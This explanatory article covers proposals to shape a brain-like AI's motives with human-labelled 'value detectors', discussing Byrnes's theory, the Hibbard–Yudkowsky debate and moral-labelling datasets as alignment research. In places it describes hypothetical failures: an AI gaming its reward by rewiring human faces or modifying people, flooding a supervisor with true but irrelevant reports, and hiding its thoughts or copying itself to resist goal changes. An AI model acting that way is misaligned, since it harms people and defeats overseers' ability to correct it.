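# Training value detectors on human-labelled situations while a brain-like AI develops

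## How a brain-like AI would learn, and where a value detector fits

Value detectors are a proposed way to give good motives to a future brain-like AI, meaning one that learns roughly as a human brain does. While the AI was learning, people would label situations it met as kind, harmful, honest and so on. Each quality would have its own detector, a learned function that takes the AI's current thoughts as input and outputs how strongly the quality is present in them. These outputs would feed into valence, the signal that makes a thought attractive or aversive to the AI and so determines which plans it pursues. If this worked, the AI would find a cruel act repellent as soon as it thought of one, before taking any action.

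Nobody has built a brain-like AI, so there are no experiments on one. The design is based on a theory of the brain by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. He published it in 2022 as a series of online posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, and revised it in January 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is broadly a machine that can do everything human minds can.) An essay in the magazine Asterisk supports the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details".

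### The part that learns and the part that steers

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series, Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain starts out emitting signals no more helpful than chance, and improves only by learning during the person's life. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex and striatum, which together make up about 80% of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10%. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is what he calls the Steering Subsystem, and it works from birth because the genome specifies its circuits. It runs reflexes. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to a circuit for running away. The Steering Subsystem also supplies the signals that train the Learning Subsystem, such as that pain is bad and that eating when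 hungry is good.

Learning from scratch is a narrower idea than the blank slate. The genome still supplies the learning rules, the learning rates and the large-scale wiring, much as an engineer can design an elaborate neural network architecture that still outputs garbage until it is trained. The learning also doesn't have to come from the environment. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but doesn't encode how to sing one. The Learning Subsystem would find out how by trial and error, and most people would rightly call the resulting song innate.

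The evidence for all this is indirect. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who hold that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head or limb movements at birth, but he warns that newborn studies can easily mislead, because a three-month-old has already had some 4 million waking seconds to learn from. His most concrete argument is anatomical. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in combinations that seem random at small scale. A genome of under one gigabyte could hardly specify each connection, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the corresponding wiring. If the mixing is random, whatever lies downstream has to learn what the mixtures mean. Byrnes himself gives more weight to having spent years explaining facts of psychology under this assumption without getting stuck. That may be a good reason for him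 to feel confident, but it is weaker evidence for other people, since he is also the judge of the explanations.

On the steering side, the Asterisk essay cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put species-specific detail in those regions and left the cortex as a general learner.

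### The same parts in the terms of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score from a reward function. A value function, or critic, learns to estimate how well things will go, and an actor chooses what to do. If the program also has a model of the world, it can plan by trying out actions in the model before taking them. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes says that the safety-relevant aspects of a brain-like AI would have much in common with actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning, except that the value function would output many numbers instead of the textbook version's one.

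| Byrnes's term | Main location in the brain | Nearest term in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Thought generator | Cortex | Actor and world-model |
| Thought assessors | Striatum and part of the amygdala | Critic, or value function |
| Steering Subsystem | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Reward function |

These parts make decisions in a loop. The thought generator produces a thought, which is whatever the world-model is representing at that moment, such as a memory, a sight or a plan to go to the gym. Each thought assessor (Byrnes guesses that a human has hundreds or thousands) takes the thought as input and outputs one number, such as how likely the thought is to lead to a sweet taste, tears or goosebumps. The Steering Subsystem combines these numbers with direct information about states such as pain and hunger to set the thought's valence. Positive valence keeps the thought in place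 long enough to drive action, while negative valence clears it away and the generator produces another, such as a plan to go to the café instead.

A value detector is a thought assessor whose training target is a human label. Evolution fixed the list of assessors in the human brain, which includes one for goosebumps but none for debt. An AI's designers could choose their own list and include kindness. They would also write the reward function, and the AI will not develop good motives if they leave it empty. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement. If its reward is always zero, its outputs stay random forever and it never starts to pursue justice.

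### A world-model without names

Skipping the labels and writing "kindness is good" into the code would be difficult because of how the AI develops its world-model, its store of concepts and predictions. The world-model grows by predictive learning, in which the system guesses what will happen next, compares the guess with what does happen, and adjusts. According to *Predictive Learning*, from the online neuroscience textbook CompCogNeuro, this works on raw data. Older image classifiers, by contrast, needed people to supply a category for every picture.

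Nobody labels the concepts a brain-like AI learns. If the AI has a concept of kindness, it is a pattern of activity among a vast number of others, and the programmer doesn't know which one. Early in training the concept may not exist at all. An AI that reads English will probably form a pattern for the word "kindness" and link it to the idea, but the word's pattern is unlabelled too. Byrnes's second post observes that evolution faced the same difficulty. Attaching positive valence to the idea of having many descendants would have been a great evolutionary advantage, but the genome cannot specify which neurons will come to represent that idea, and some people never form it.

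The Asterisk essay relates this to cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which asks how abstract symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Its example is a researcher who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist she admires. The shame comes largely from hardwired circuits, which contain no representation of "scientist" or "admire". Something therefore has to link these learned concepts to the innate reaction, and in Byrnes's theory the thought assessors do this.

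Engineers could look for the kindness pattern by inspecting the network. Byrnes supports such research but doubts that it would be enough on its own, because the store would have millions of entries, some would be impossible to describe, and all could change as the AI kept learning.

### One training step

*The short-term predictor*, the fourth post, describes the mechanism in the brain. A predictor receives context, a large bundle of signals that may or may not be relevant, and outputs a prediction. A moment later, a supervisor signal shows what the output should have been. Byrnes's example is someone on a golf course who keeps hearing a shout of "Fore!" and getting hit in the face half a second later. Each blow strengthens the connections from the context signals that were active just before it, and soon the person flinches at the shout.

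For a value detector the context is the AI's current thought and the supervisor is the label. In the simplest version, each feature of the thought has an activity xᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the detector's output is the sum

d = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

When a label y arrives, each weight changes by

Δwᵢ = η (y − d) xᵢ

where y − d is the error and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose the AI watches one person help another in a kitchen, perhaps in a labelled video. Two features are active, which an outsider might call "helping" and "kitchen". All weights start at zero and η is 0.25. The detector outputs 0, a human labels the scene 1 for kindness, the error is 1, and both weights rise to 0.25. The next time the scene appears, the detector outputs 0.5 before the label arrives, and the label then raises both weights to 0.375. The AI next sees a quarrel in a kitchen, labelled 0. The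 detector outputs 0.375, so the weight on "kitchen" drops to about 0.28. The weight on "helping" doesn't change because that feature was absent from the quarrel. With enough variety in the scenes, the weight on "kitchen" falls to about zero.

This step assumes that the pattern active when the label arrives is the one the labeller had in mind, which is a problem in its own right. But the step has two useful properties. First, the error has a size and a direction, so the detector learns faster than it would from a bare reward, which does not indicate the right output. Second, the input is a thought, so the detector can respond to things that have not happened. If the AI considers a plan in which someone gets help, and the same "helping" pattern is active, the detector fires in response to the plan.

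Labels would be rare. *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, the fifth post, describes how the brain might cope with the same shortage. Most of the time, a predictor's target is its own output a moment later. As long as the context holds steady, the error is zero and nothing changes. Occasionally, the hardwired circuits have firm information and override the prediction. In a steady context, the predictor learns only from these overrides. Byrnes illustrates this with valence. A man who feels cold thinks of his sweater and walks upstairs to get it. He feels the pleasure only when he puts the sweater on thirty seconds later, but he has had the idea of fetching it in mind the whole time, so the idea becomes linked to the pleasure in one step. Next time, the idea alone is enough to get him up the stairs.

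In textbook reinforcement learning, value is the expected sum of all future rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain does something closer to predicting the next override, partly because a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad as one that hurts for twenty. He does not think the difference matters much overall.

### How the valence of a thought adds up

Most thoughts have several parts, and Byrnes has a simple model of how they combine. Imagine that the person you admire most in the world tells you, with feeling, that the moon is wonderful, and you are converted. Your valence for the concept "moon" has jumped. You had no particular opinion on moon-themed trading cards, but the thought of collecting them now appeals to you, and so does the thought of volunteering for a lunar mission, because each has the moon in it. Roughly, the valence of a composite thought is a weighted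 average of the valences of its parts:

V(thought) ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, with the a's summing to 1

As an illustration, if "moon" now has a valence of +8, "poster on a wall" and "white circle on black" each have a valence of 0, and "moon" gets half the weight, then the thought of a moon poster has a valence of +4. The same arithmetic can make a dull chore attractive. An AI that cared about people might be indifferent to recharging its battery, but the thought of recharging in order to help someone later would get positive valence from the part about helping.

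Byrnes offers this as a simple and not too unrealistic model, and gives no measurements to support it. He points out at least one case where it fails. Someone who loves the moon hates the thought of a villain blowing it up, even though that thought includes the moon. He suggests that the thought has two steps, in which the moon is there and then gone, and that the loss turns the thought's value from positive to negative. He relates this to how value-learning algorithms respond to change over time, but says he is unsure of the details. Those details would also matter for kindness, because a plan to prevent someone's act of kindness contains the concept of kindness, and plain averaging would give the plan credit for that.

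The weights also cause trouble, because they depend on what the thinker is attending to. The same visit to a sick friend can come to mind as "helping" or as "losing my afternoon", with different valences. A detector scores the thought as the AI frames it.

### If the cortex does not learn from scratch

Byrnes says that most evolutionary psychologists would probably reject his premise. He names Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, whose tradition holds that evolution built specialised modules into the mind. He also expects disagreement from Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thinking as probabilistic programs. People who talk of "evolutionary pretraining" disagree too, because they think the newborn cortex resembles a network that has already had a round of training. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as an ally, and probably Jeff Hawkins and Dileep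 George. He is not sure whether his view is mainstream, since few neuroscientists frame the question this way.

A commenter on the fourth post challenged Byrnes with the example of the Virginia opossum. After a gestation of 11 to 13 days, the newborn climbs into its mother's pouch and latches on to a teat, which seemed to the commenter too elaborate for a reflex and too early for learning. The commenter suggested that predictors might start with some hardwired settings and learn from there. Byrnes replied that infant rats without a cortex appear to suckle normally, so the brainstem may be enough. He also thought that his account would change little if the commenter were right, because there would still have to be a learning algorithm and supervisory signals, and the genome still could not depend on any particular neuron coming to have a particular meaning.

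That seems right for a few hardwired settings. The objection would do more damage to his argument if evolution had put something like a concept of kindness, or of cheating, at a fixed place in the cortex. Human decency would then be weaker evidence that a general learner plus the right teaching signals can produce good motives, and engineers who copied the brain might inherit a known place to attach valence. But if an AI's world-model came from a learning algorithm, its unnamed concepts would still be a problem, whatever turned out to be true of infants.

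### What language models can stand in for

Because no brain-like AI exists yet, researchers can only test detectors on existing systems, mainly language models. In the announcement of his revised series, Byrnes calls language models and brain-like AI "profoundly different algorithm classes". A language model gets its abilities overwhelmingly by imitating what people have written, and in his view that is also why it mostly follows instructions in a common-sense way. A brain-like AI would choose its plans by valence and could not rely on imitation. The Asterisk essay reports that many AI researchers disagree with Byrnes more fundamentally. They think large enough language models may never need brain-like learning, in which case his theory would have little to offer AI safety.

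Byrnes's objection applies more strongly to motives than to concepts. Language models and brain-like AIs both learn by predicting raw data, and CompCogNeuro uses GPT to showcase this kind of learning. If a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, can pick out honesty in a language model, that is some reason to expect a similar detector to find honesty in another network that learned by prediction. How a language model behaves after someone strengthens or weakens such a concept is a much poorer guide to how a brain-like AI would behave, because a brain-like AI would keep learning after the change and would keep searching for plans that score well.

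## The proposed scheme and its history

The idea of training a machine to recognise something good, and then using that recognition to motivate the machine, is two decades older than Byrnes's theory. So far, people have argued about the idea, but nobody has tried any version of it on a brain-like AI.

### Hibbard's machine that recognises happiness

Bill Hibbard set out an early version of the scheme in a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Hibbard, a visualisation researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was unhappy with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm people. He argued that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Since a learning machine needs some values to reinforce its behaviour anyway, he thought designers should choose values that amount to love for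 all humans.

Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into a more complex machine, which would get positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. The complex machine could also learn to predict people's future happiness, and its predictions would count as values too.

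Hibbard saw immediately that a machine could raise average happiness by letting unhappy people die. If three people have happiness scores of 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, but it rises to 8.5 if the third person dies. He therefore warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number of this kind. He wanted the machine to act like a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed, but he gave no formula for that.

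Hibbard's recogniser scores observations of people, so it works like part of a reward function, whereas a value detector scores the AI's thoughts, including plans it has not carried out. Only the predictions of future happiness that Hibbard added do something similar.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, were already arguing about this idea on a mailing list in 2003. In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky quoted the proposal and asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, which no such picture would fool. In a longer response, *Reply to AIRisk*, he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control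 the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky maintained that the problem applied to supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) in general. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had only pointed to specific cases, such as primitive neural networks.

Two years later, Yudkowsky made the general argument, about how much labelled examples can determine, in *Magical Categories* (2008). A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A category either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2ᴺ possible categories. An astronomical number of them would fit any set of labels people could realistically supply.

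A two-by-two black-and-white image can take 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible categories, each a different way to divide those forms into members and non-members. If a human labels ten of the 16 images, each label rules out half of the remaining categories, which leaves 64. Each of the six unlabelled images belongs to exactly 32 of those 64, so the labels leave its membership entirely open. The learner's choice among the 64 depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some categories to others.

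In Yudkowsky's example, an AI learns from three pictures of smiles, labelled positive, and several pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. The AI later becomes superintelligent and comes across molecular smiley faces. A category that includes them fits the old labels as well as one that excludes them. He argues that people think it obvious to exclude them because they know what they want the category for. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

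He also argues that some borderline cases have no answer until people work one out. He mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. An AI could study pictures of every living and dead person in ancient Greece without learning whether ending life support would be murder, since whoever labelled the pictures would never have had to consider the question.

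Much of the dispute is about which machine does the recognising. In the 2001 column, a relatively simple machine does it, and engineers then hard-wire what it has learned. If the recogniser stays as it was, it does not improve when the rest of the AI becomes more intelligent. The AI could then know that a molecular smiley is not a person and still get its reward from it, so Yudkowsky's scenario is not contradictory. In his reply, Hibbard assumed a far better recogniser than the column had described, and the smiley is a weak example against that one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a related point in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He wrote that an intelligent machine needs deep and reliable abstractions, so it might fill the world with happy faces if that were its goal, but not because it had confused them with happy people.

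Yudkowsky's other objection would apply even if the recogniser agreed with Hibbard about every human smile. While the AI was weak, it would seem to work well, because it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. Hibbard had revised his proposal in 2004 so that the recogniser would keep learning, guided by people's agreement. Yudkowsky thought the AI would then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes.

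In September 2012, Hibbard conceded in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face claim but called it moot. He considered his old idea superseded by his paper from that year, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, which proposes an agent that works in two stages.

### Two routes to good motives

In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of his series, Byrnes describes one possible approach to the problem, which he calls "Controlled AGI". The designers decide what the AI should want, such as to make the world better or to design a solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and then try more or less directly to make it want that. Training value detectors on human labels is an example of this approach.

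Byrnes calls the other route "Social-instinct AGI". Researchers would work out which innate drives in the human hypothalamus and brainstem give rise to our social and moral intuitions. They would probably remove some, such as jealousy, and build the rest into the AI. They would not know exactly what goals the AI would end up with, and their confidence in it would come from understanding the process that produced those goals. The AI would need suitable experience as well as suitable drives. Byrnes points out that experience alone isn't enough, since people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees in loving human families, and it often ends badly.

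Social instincts sometimes produce decent people, which is some evidence that they can work. There is no comparable example in nature of a controlled AGI, and Byrnes acknowledged that building one might be impossible. He recommended that researchers pursue both routes, partly because a design could combine them.

### Training detectors on labelled video

Byrnes's first version of the scheme begins with a list of detectors. His suggestions include one for "this plan involves me being helpful" and one for "this plan does not involve deceiving or manipulating anyone". The list might also include a detector for the job at hand, such as designing better solar panels.

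The AI then watches YouTube videos that people have labelled throughout to mark when each detector should be active. When two characters are lying to each other, for example, the label gives the target output for the deception detector, which learns from it as in the kitchen example. The AI doesn't have to act in the world at this stage, so a half-trained detector can do little damage.

When the AI is ready for real work, the designers turn off the labelled videos and freeze the detectors by setting their error signals to zero, so their weights stop changing. The world-model continues to learn, however, and Byrnes was not sure a frozen detector would keep up with it. He suggested the AI might have to go back to labelled videos from time to time.

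From then on, the detectors score the AI's own plans, and the AI should find a plan to trick its supervisor unattractive. However, the videos only show people deceiving each other, and it is unclear whether labels on their behaviour can give the AI preferences about its own behaviour.

In a reply to a reader, Byrnes described a simpler variant with a single detector, for human flourishing. People would label the moments in the videos when a good example of flourishing appeared or someone said "human flourishing". He expected the detector to become linked most strongly to the AI's concept of flourishing, and less strongly to related concepts such as happiness, love and wisdom. The AI would then get reward in proportion to how strongly each thought activated the detector. Byrnes called this a "lousy way" to do it, but said it had more than zero chance of working after much more thought.

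The reader thought people would have to do more and more work to judge an AI's plans as it became more capable. Byrnes replied that under this scheme people only label videos and never judge plans. This takes less work, but it also means no human checks how the detector scores a plan unlike anything in the videos. The reader raised that too, and Byrnes agreed it was a problem.

Yudkowsky's counting argument also applies here, but with less force. Hibbard's recogniser would learn from faces and voices, whereas Byrnes's detector reads a world-model that has already sorted sights and sounds into concepts like people, promises and lies. A detector that can only add up weights on those concepts cannot represent most of the 2ᴺ categories. This is a strong inductive bias, which helps if the AI's concepts resemble ours. But several of the remaining categories could fit the labels equally well. A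 good world-model would contain both "being kind" and "looking kind to an onlooker", and most labelled scenes of one would also be scenes of the other.

### Finding one concept and raising its valence

Byrnes later wrote up a simpler plan, which he described as one for "mediocre alignment". It applies the moon example from his model of valence to an AI: designers would try to make the AI devoted to human flourishing by giving that concept a very high valence. The steps are roughly these:

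1. Train the AI as though only its abilities mattered, until it has heard enough human language to have a concept of human flourishing.
2. Play it videos in which people say "human flourishing", and record which of its artificial neurons become active.
3. Study when else those neurons are active and what they connect to, in order to confirm that they represent the right concept.
4. Edit the value function so that this pattern has an extremely high valence, and perhaps set the valence of everything else to zero.
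5. Let the AI make plans.

Step 3 includes a check because the recorded pattern might represent "a person saying the words", or even "a person saying the words in a YouTube video". Byrnes also wants to be sure that the AI considers the real world, and not the videos, to be real. He thinks this could require some training with a robot body.

Step 4 could leave the AI incompetent. An all-knowing planner could think of recharging its battery only as a way to help people, but a real one has to save effort by valuing useful habits directly. Byrnes suggests letting the old valences fade slowly while useful activities acquire new ones from the flourishing they help bring about. But nothing in the code would mark these activities as mere means, so the AI might start to pursue them at the expense of flourishing. Byrnes hopes that activities which get their valence from flourishing would always have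 a lower valence than flourishing itself.

He also thinks the AI wouldn't cheat by altering its own mind so that it falsely believed people were flourishing. It would judge a plan to do that, like any other thought, by its current valences. Similarly, someone who loves the moon doesn't want to be deluded into thinking that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon.

The same reasoning gives some protection against the error that Hibbard admitted. An AI that wanted to see smiles would have a strong reason to rewire people's faces, whereas one that valued flourishing would compare that plan with its idea of flourishing and presumably find a poor match. The protection depends on how good that idea is, because a plan to keep everyone pleasantly drugged might match it better than rewiring faces would.

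### What each version needs

| | Labelled video | Editing one concept |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Many, throughout the videos and for every quality | Few: enough uses of a phrase to locate a pattern |
| Timing | Alongside the growth of the world-model, with possible refreshers later | One intervention, after the concept forms and before the AI can resist |
| Interpretability | Useful for checking, but the learning rule finds the pattern by itself | Essential for confirming that the pattern is the right one |

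If a detector trained on labelled video wrongly associates kindness with kitchens, the next few scenes can correct it. Editing a concept relies on a single choice of pattern, so if the designers choose the wrong one, the AI comes to value the wrong thing. However, the designers can inspect the pattern before making the edit, while people who label videos may never find out what their detector has learned.

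Labels can also come too early. If the AI has no concept of kindness yet, the detector will attach weight to whatever cruder concepts are active, and later labels will have to undo this. The concept-editing plan avoids this problem by waiting, but the designers could wait too long. An AI that understands human flourishing may also be close to understanding that its programmers are about to change what it wants, and it could hide its thoughts or make backup copies of itself. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between the two stages of understanding and doesn't regard the problem as unsolvable. A closed environment, such as the simulated worlds proposed by the researcher Jacob Cannell, might widen the gap, as might an early stage of training in which the AI only watches and predicts.

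The two versions differ most in how much they rely on interpretability. Byrnes doubted that people could reliably read an AI's plans, which is a reason to let a learning rule find the pattern. But the concept-editing plan only requires people to recognise one familiar concept, which is a much smaller task than reading a whole plan.

### Byrnes's verdict, then and in 2026

Byrnes called the concept-editing plan the least bad one he knew. He wrote that it was more or less what he would suggest trying if someone published a dangerous brain-like algorithm tomorrow. The plan met what he called a low bar, which was that "as far as I know, it might turn out OK". He was mildly sceptical, though his view shifted. He could imagine the AI wiping out humanity or bringing about a rather good future, and he had no point of reference because its motives would be unlike those of any human or animal.

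This made Byrnes more optimistic than some of his colleagues. He thought Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, was at least 90% confident that nobody would get an AI's motives anywhere near the intended target. But Byrnes was judging whether a crude plan might happen to work. He said he was stumped on how to find a Controlled AGI plan that people could trust in advance, and he was already putting much of his effort into social instincts.

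By 2026 his preference had grown stronger. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes starts from human social instincts and says he is "much more pessimistic" about the other route. He does not know how to motivate a brain-like AI with a complicated goal described in words. He has ideas for installing simpler targets, such as single concrete concepts or people's feelings, but an AI that pursued one of those ruthlessly would either be dangerous itself or do little to protect the world from other dangerous AIs. He therefore wants to add sincere helpfulness and scrupulous honesty, which he believes can only come from something like pride in being a certain kind of person.

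Byrnes would build the AI's motives mainly from two drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes a friend's approval pleasant to think about and their disapproval unpleasant. He thinks that in humans it develops into pride and respect for norms. He would leave out two hostile drives, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights.

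Sympathy Reward on its own resembles what Hibbard proposed in 2001, and Byrnes expects it to fail in much the way Hibbard came to recognise. A powerful AI with only this drive might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this, because people don't want to be treated like that and the AI would take pride in respecting their wishes. For this to work, sympathy must be strong enough to matter but not so strong that it overrides everything else, and Byrnes doesn't know what the right setting is. He also spent a long time considering whether an AI too powerful to ever be caught lying would still take pride in being honest. He concluded that it could, but only in certain setups.

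These arguments rest on his theory of how the drives work in humans and, in places, on introspection about his own honesty. He says the ideas are new and badly need scrutiny. He would currently most like to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that enjoys working things out and telling people what it finds. He expects even this plan to fail, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

The new approach may still use human labels. An AI can't feel Sympathy Reward unless something in it registers that a person is happy or in pain, in a form that the hand-written part of its code can use. Byrnes lists three ways to arrange this. The AI could have human-like emotions of its own and learn to recognise them in others. Programmers could design the emotion concepts by hand. He suspects this makes little sense, because the hard part is how an emotion relates to everything else in the world,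 which the AI has to learn. Or the AI could form its own concepts of people's emotions by watching many videos of people, and programmers could then find and label those concepts. He leans towards this last option.

In Byrnes's earlier scheme, people label scenes as kind to train a kindness detector. For Sympathy Reward, they would instead identify the AI's concept of a person in pain, and a drive written by the programmers would make that pain unpleasant to the AI. The AI's liking for kindness would have to grow out of this with experience. These labels should be more reliable, because it is usually easier to agree on whether a person is in pain than on whether someone acted kindly. But Byrnes thinks that all three options would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions and moods, which nobody has. Labelled emotion concepts would also become outdated as the AI learned, so the designers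 would again have to decide whether to keep updating them. Byrnes has not resolved this, and it is his main reservation about the option he prefers.

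## Choosing the concepts, the situations and the form of the labels

Before anyone labels a scene, the designers have to decide which detectors they want and what form the labels should take. Byrnes has written a fair amount about the first choice but very little about the second. The best guide to the second is a handful of datasets that researchers built to test whether AI models understand everyday morality. The researchers weren't trying to train value detectors, but they also had to decide what to show people and what to ask them, and they recorded how they did it.

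### Three groups of detectors

Byrnes sorts the possible detectors into three groups. The safety group would cover helpfulness, deception, hurting people, and tampering with the AI's own code and motives. He thinks a detector for helpfulness might make the others unnecessary, but he would still keep them separate so that the designers could change their relative weights while the AI was running. Deception and self-tampering also merit their own detectors because they are useful for almost any goal, so an AI is especially likely to think of them.

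The task group covers the job at hand, such as designing solar panels. Byrnes thinks building an AI's motives from this group alone would be obviously catastrophic. He isn't sure the group is needed, since a helpful AI whose supervisor wants better solar panels would already want to design them.

Detectors in the monitoring group would have no influence on the AI's motivations. Byrnes suggests 30,000 of them, one for every word in the dictionary, with their outputs sent to the programmers for testing and debugging. He doesn't know how much computing this would take. It might add only 1% to the AI's total, but he also thinks the brain uses far more neurons to predict valence than to predict salivation, and predicts valence far more accurately as a result.

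Some of Byrnes's safety detectors are defined by a negative, such as "this plan does not involve deceiving anyone". A labeller would have to mark nearly every moment of every video for such a detector, because few moments involve deception. It would be easier to train a detector for deception and have the reward code treat its output as negative reward.

### Permitted things and forbidden things

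One detector on the safety list is for "things that an ethical human would plausibly do". Byrnes includes it because, if the designers rule out certain bad plans, a capable planner will look for the best plan they forgot to rule out. For example, an AI that finds lying unpleasant might overwhelm its supervisor with true but irrelevant reports.

The two detectors differ on plans that resemble nothing in the labelled examples. For such a plan, none of the features with any weight is active, so the output is roughly zero. That score passes the plan under a deception detector but fails it under the ethical-person detector, which passes only plans that resemble decent conduct.

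Byrnes doesn't think this would be enough on its own. A bad plan can share many features with good ones, such as polite emails and properly completed forms. The detector would also give low scores to good plans that no ethical person has ever carried out, which is a drawback in an AI meant to invent things. And it needs many examples of ordinary decency, which people rarely write about.

### Why a familiar concept

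Byrnes chose "human flourishing" for the plan that raises the valence of one concept. He considered Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly, but rejected it because he would have no idea how well a described future matched it. In his mind, the concept most resembles philosophical blog posts and thought experiments, so a detector for it might end up responding to those.

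A commenter proposed a different target, increasing the total subjective utility of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are. Byrnes thought this sounded good but was a complicated thought with several steps, whereas his plan needs a single chunk in the world-model. If the target has no pattern of its own, a label will strengthen the patterns for its parts, and the detector may respond to any talk of consciousness or adding things up.

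The labellers have the same limitation as the AI. Most people can tell within seconds whether a scene shows kindness, but nobody can do this for consciousness-weighted utility. The drawback of familiar concepts is that they have no definitions to consult in unusual cases. Byrnes calls the AI's concept of flourishing a fuzzy bundle of associations.

He also passed over "I am being helpful", even though it is on his safety list. To find that concept in the AI, people would have to identify moments when the AI was sincerely helpful, and its behaviour would look the same if it were only pretending.

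### How much one label should cover

The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes sensitivity to ethics as a reliable capacity to detect and respond to the ethically relevant features of "situations, actions, agents, and outcomes". A labeller could judge any of these, and the judgements may differ. For example, a careless driver who gets home safely has acted badly, but the outcome is good.

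Giving each scenario a single label takes the least labelling work. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach in much of its ETHICS dataset. The dataset's section on commonsense morality has about 10,000 scenarios of one or two sentences and 11,000 longer ones of up to six paragraphs. When a scenario is six paragraphs long, the learner has to infer which sentence led to the label.

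Byrnes's plan attaches labels to moments of video, which suits the learning rule because each label arrives while the relevant thought is active. But judging an hour of video every second would take 3,600 judgements for each quality. Labellers could reduce this by marking only where a stretch of kindness or deception begins and ends. Hindsight can also distort the labels. If a labeller knows from the last scene that a gift in the first was a bribe, and marks the gift as corrupt, the AI gets a label that nothing on screen yet supports and may learn to distrust gifts. Labellers should therefore judge each moment by what a viewer could know at that point.

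Labelling single actions makes it clear who did what. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) includes the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me" and gives four rules of thumb for it: it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want revenge. The rules about injury and revenge apply to the narrator, and the other two apply to the friend. A single label on the whole situation would mix up the two people. The extra detail took a lot of work. Three workers marked the people in each situation, others wrote the rules, and a further round of annotation identified the action in each rule and the person it concerned.

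The same can be done with video. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses clips from cameras that people wore to test judgments about what the wearer should do next. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud, so the wearer has a reason to help and a reason to keep a safe distance. Each clip comes with five possible answers, and the labels record which is best and which are at least sensible. Judging the answers this way is close to what a value detector does when it scores a plan.

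### Yes or no, a scale, or a ranking

For the short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS, workers wrote one story in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does something not clearly wrong. These instructions are easy to follow, but the second category includes both heroic acts and trivial ones such as making toast. A detector trained on these labels could learn to recognise clear wrongs, but not to distinguish good acts from neutral ones.

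Yes-or-no labels also lose information about degree. A fraud and a false compliment about someone's jumper would both get the label 1 for deception. The detector's output can still fall between 0 and 1, because the learning rule moves it towards the average label for similar thoughts. But an output of 0.5 might mean either that a plan is mildly deceptive or that half of the similar scenes had the label 1.

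A graded scale records degree directly. Forbes and colleagues used five points, from "very bad" (slashing someone's tyres) to "very good" (buying groceries for a neighbour who is short of money). But nobody knows how far apart the points are. Forbes and colleagues coded them from −2 to 2 to plot them, and acknowledge in a footnote that this is an abuse of notation. Training a value detector would also require numbers that assume a spacing between the points, because its learning rule subtracts the output from the label.

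Rankings avoid the need for a scale. In the part of ETHICS about well-being, workers put scenarios in order of how pleasant they would be for the person in them. A model then learns a score U for each scenario by minimising

L = −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and s₁ is the scenario that people ranked higher. If the model scores s₁ higher by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores s₁ lower by 2, the loss is about 2.13, so training pushes the scores into the human order.

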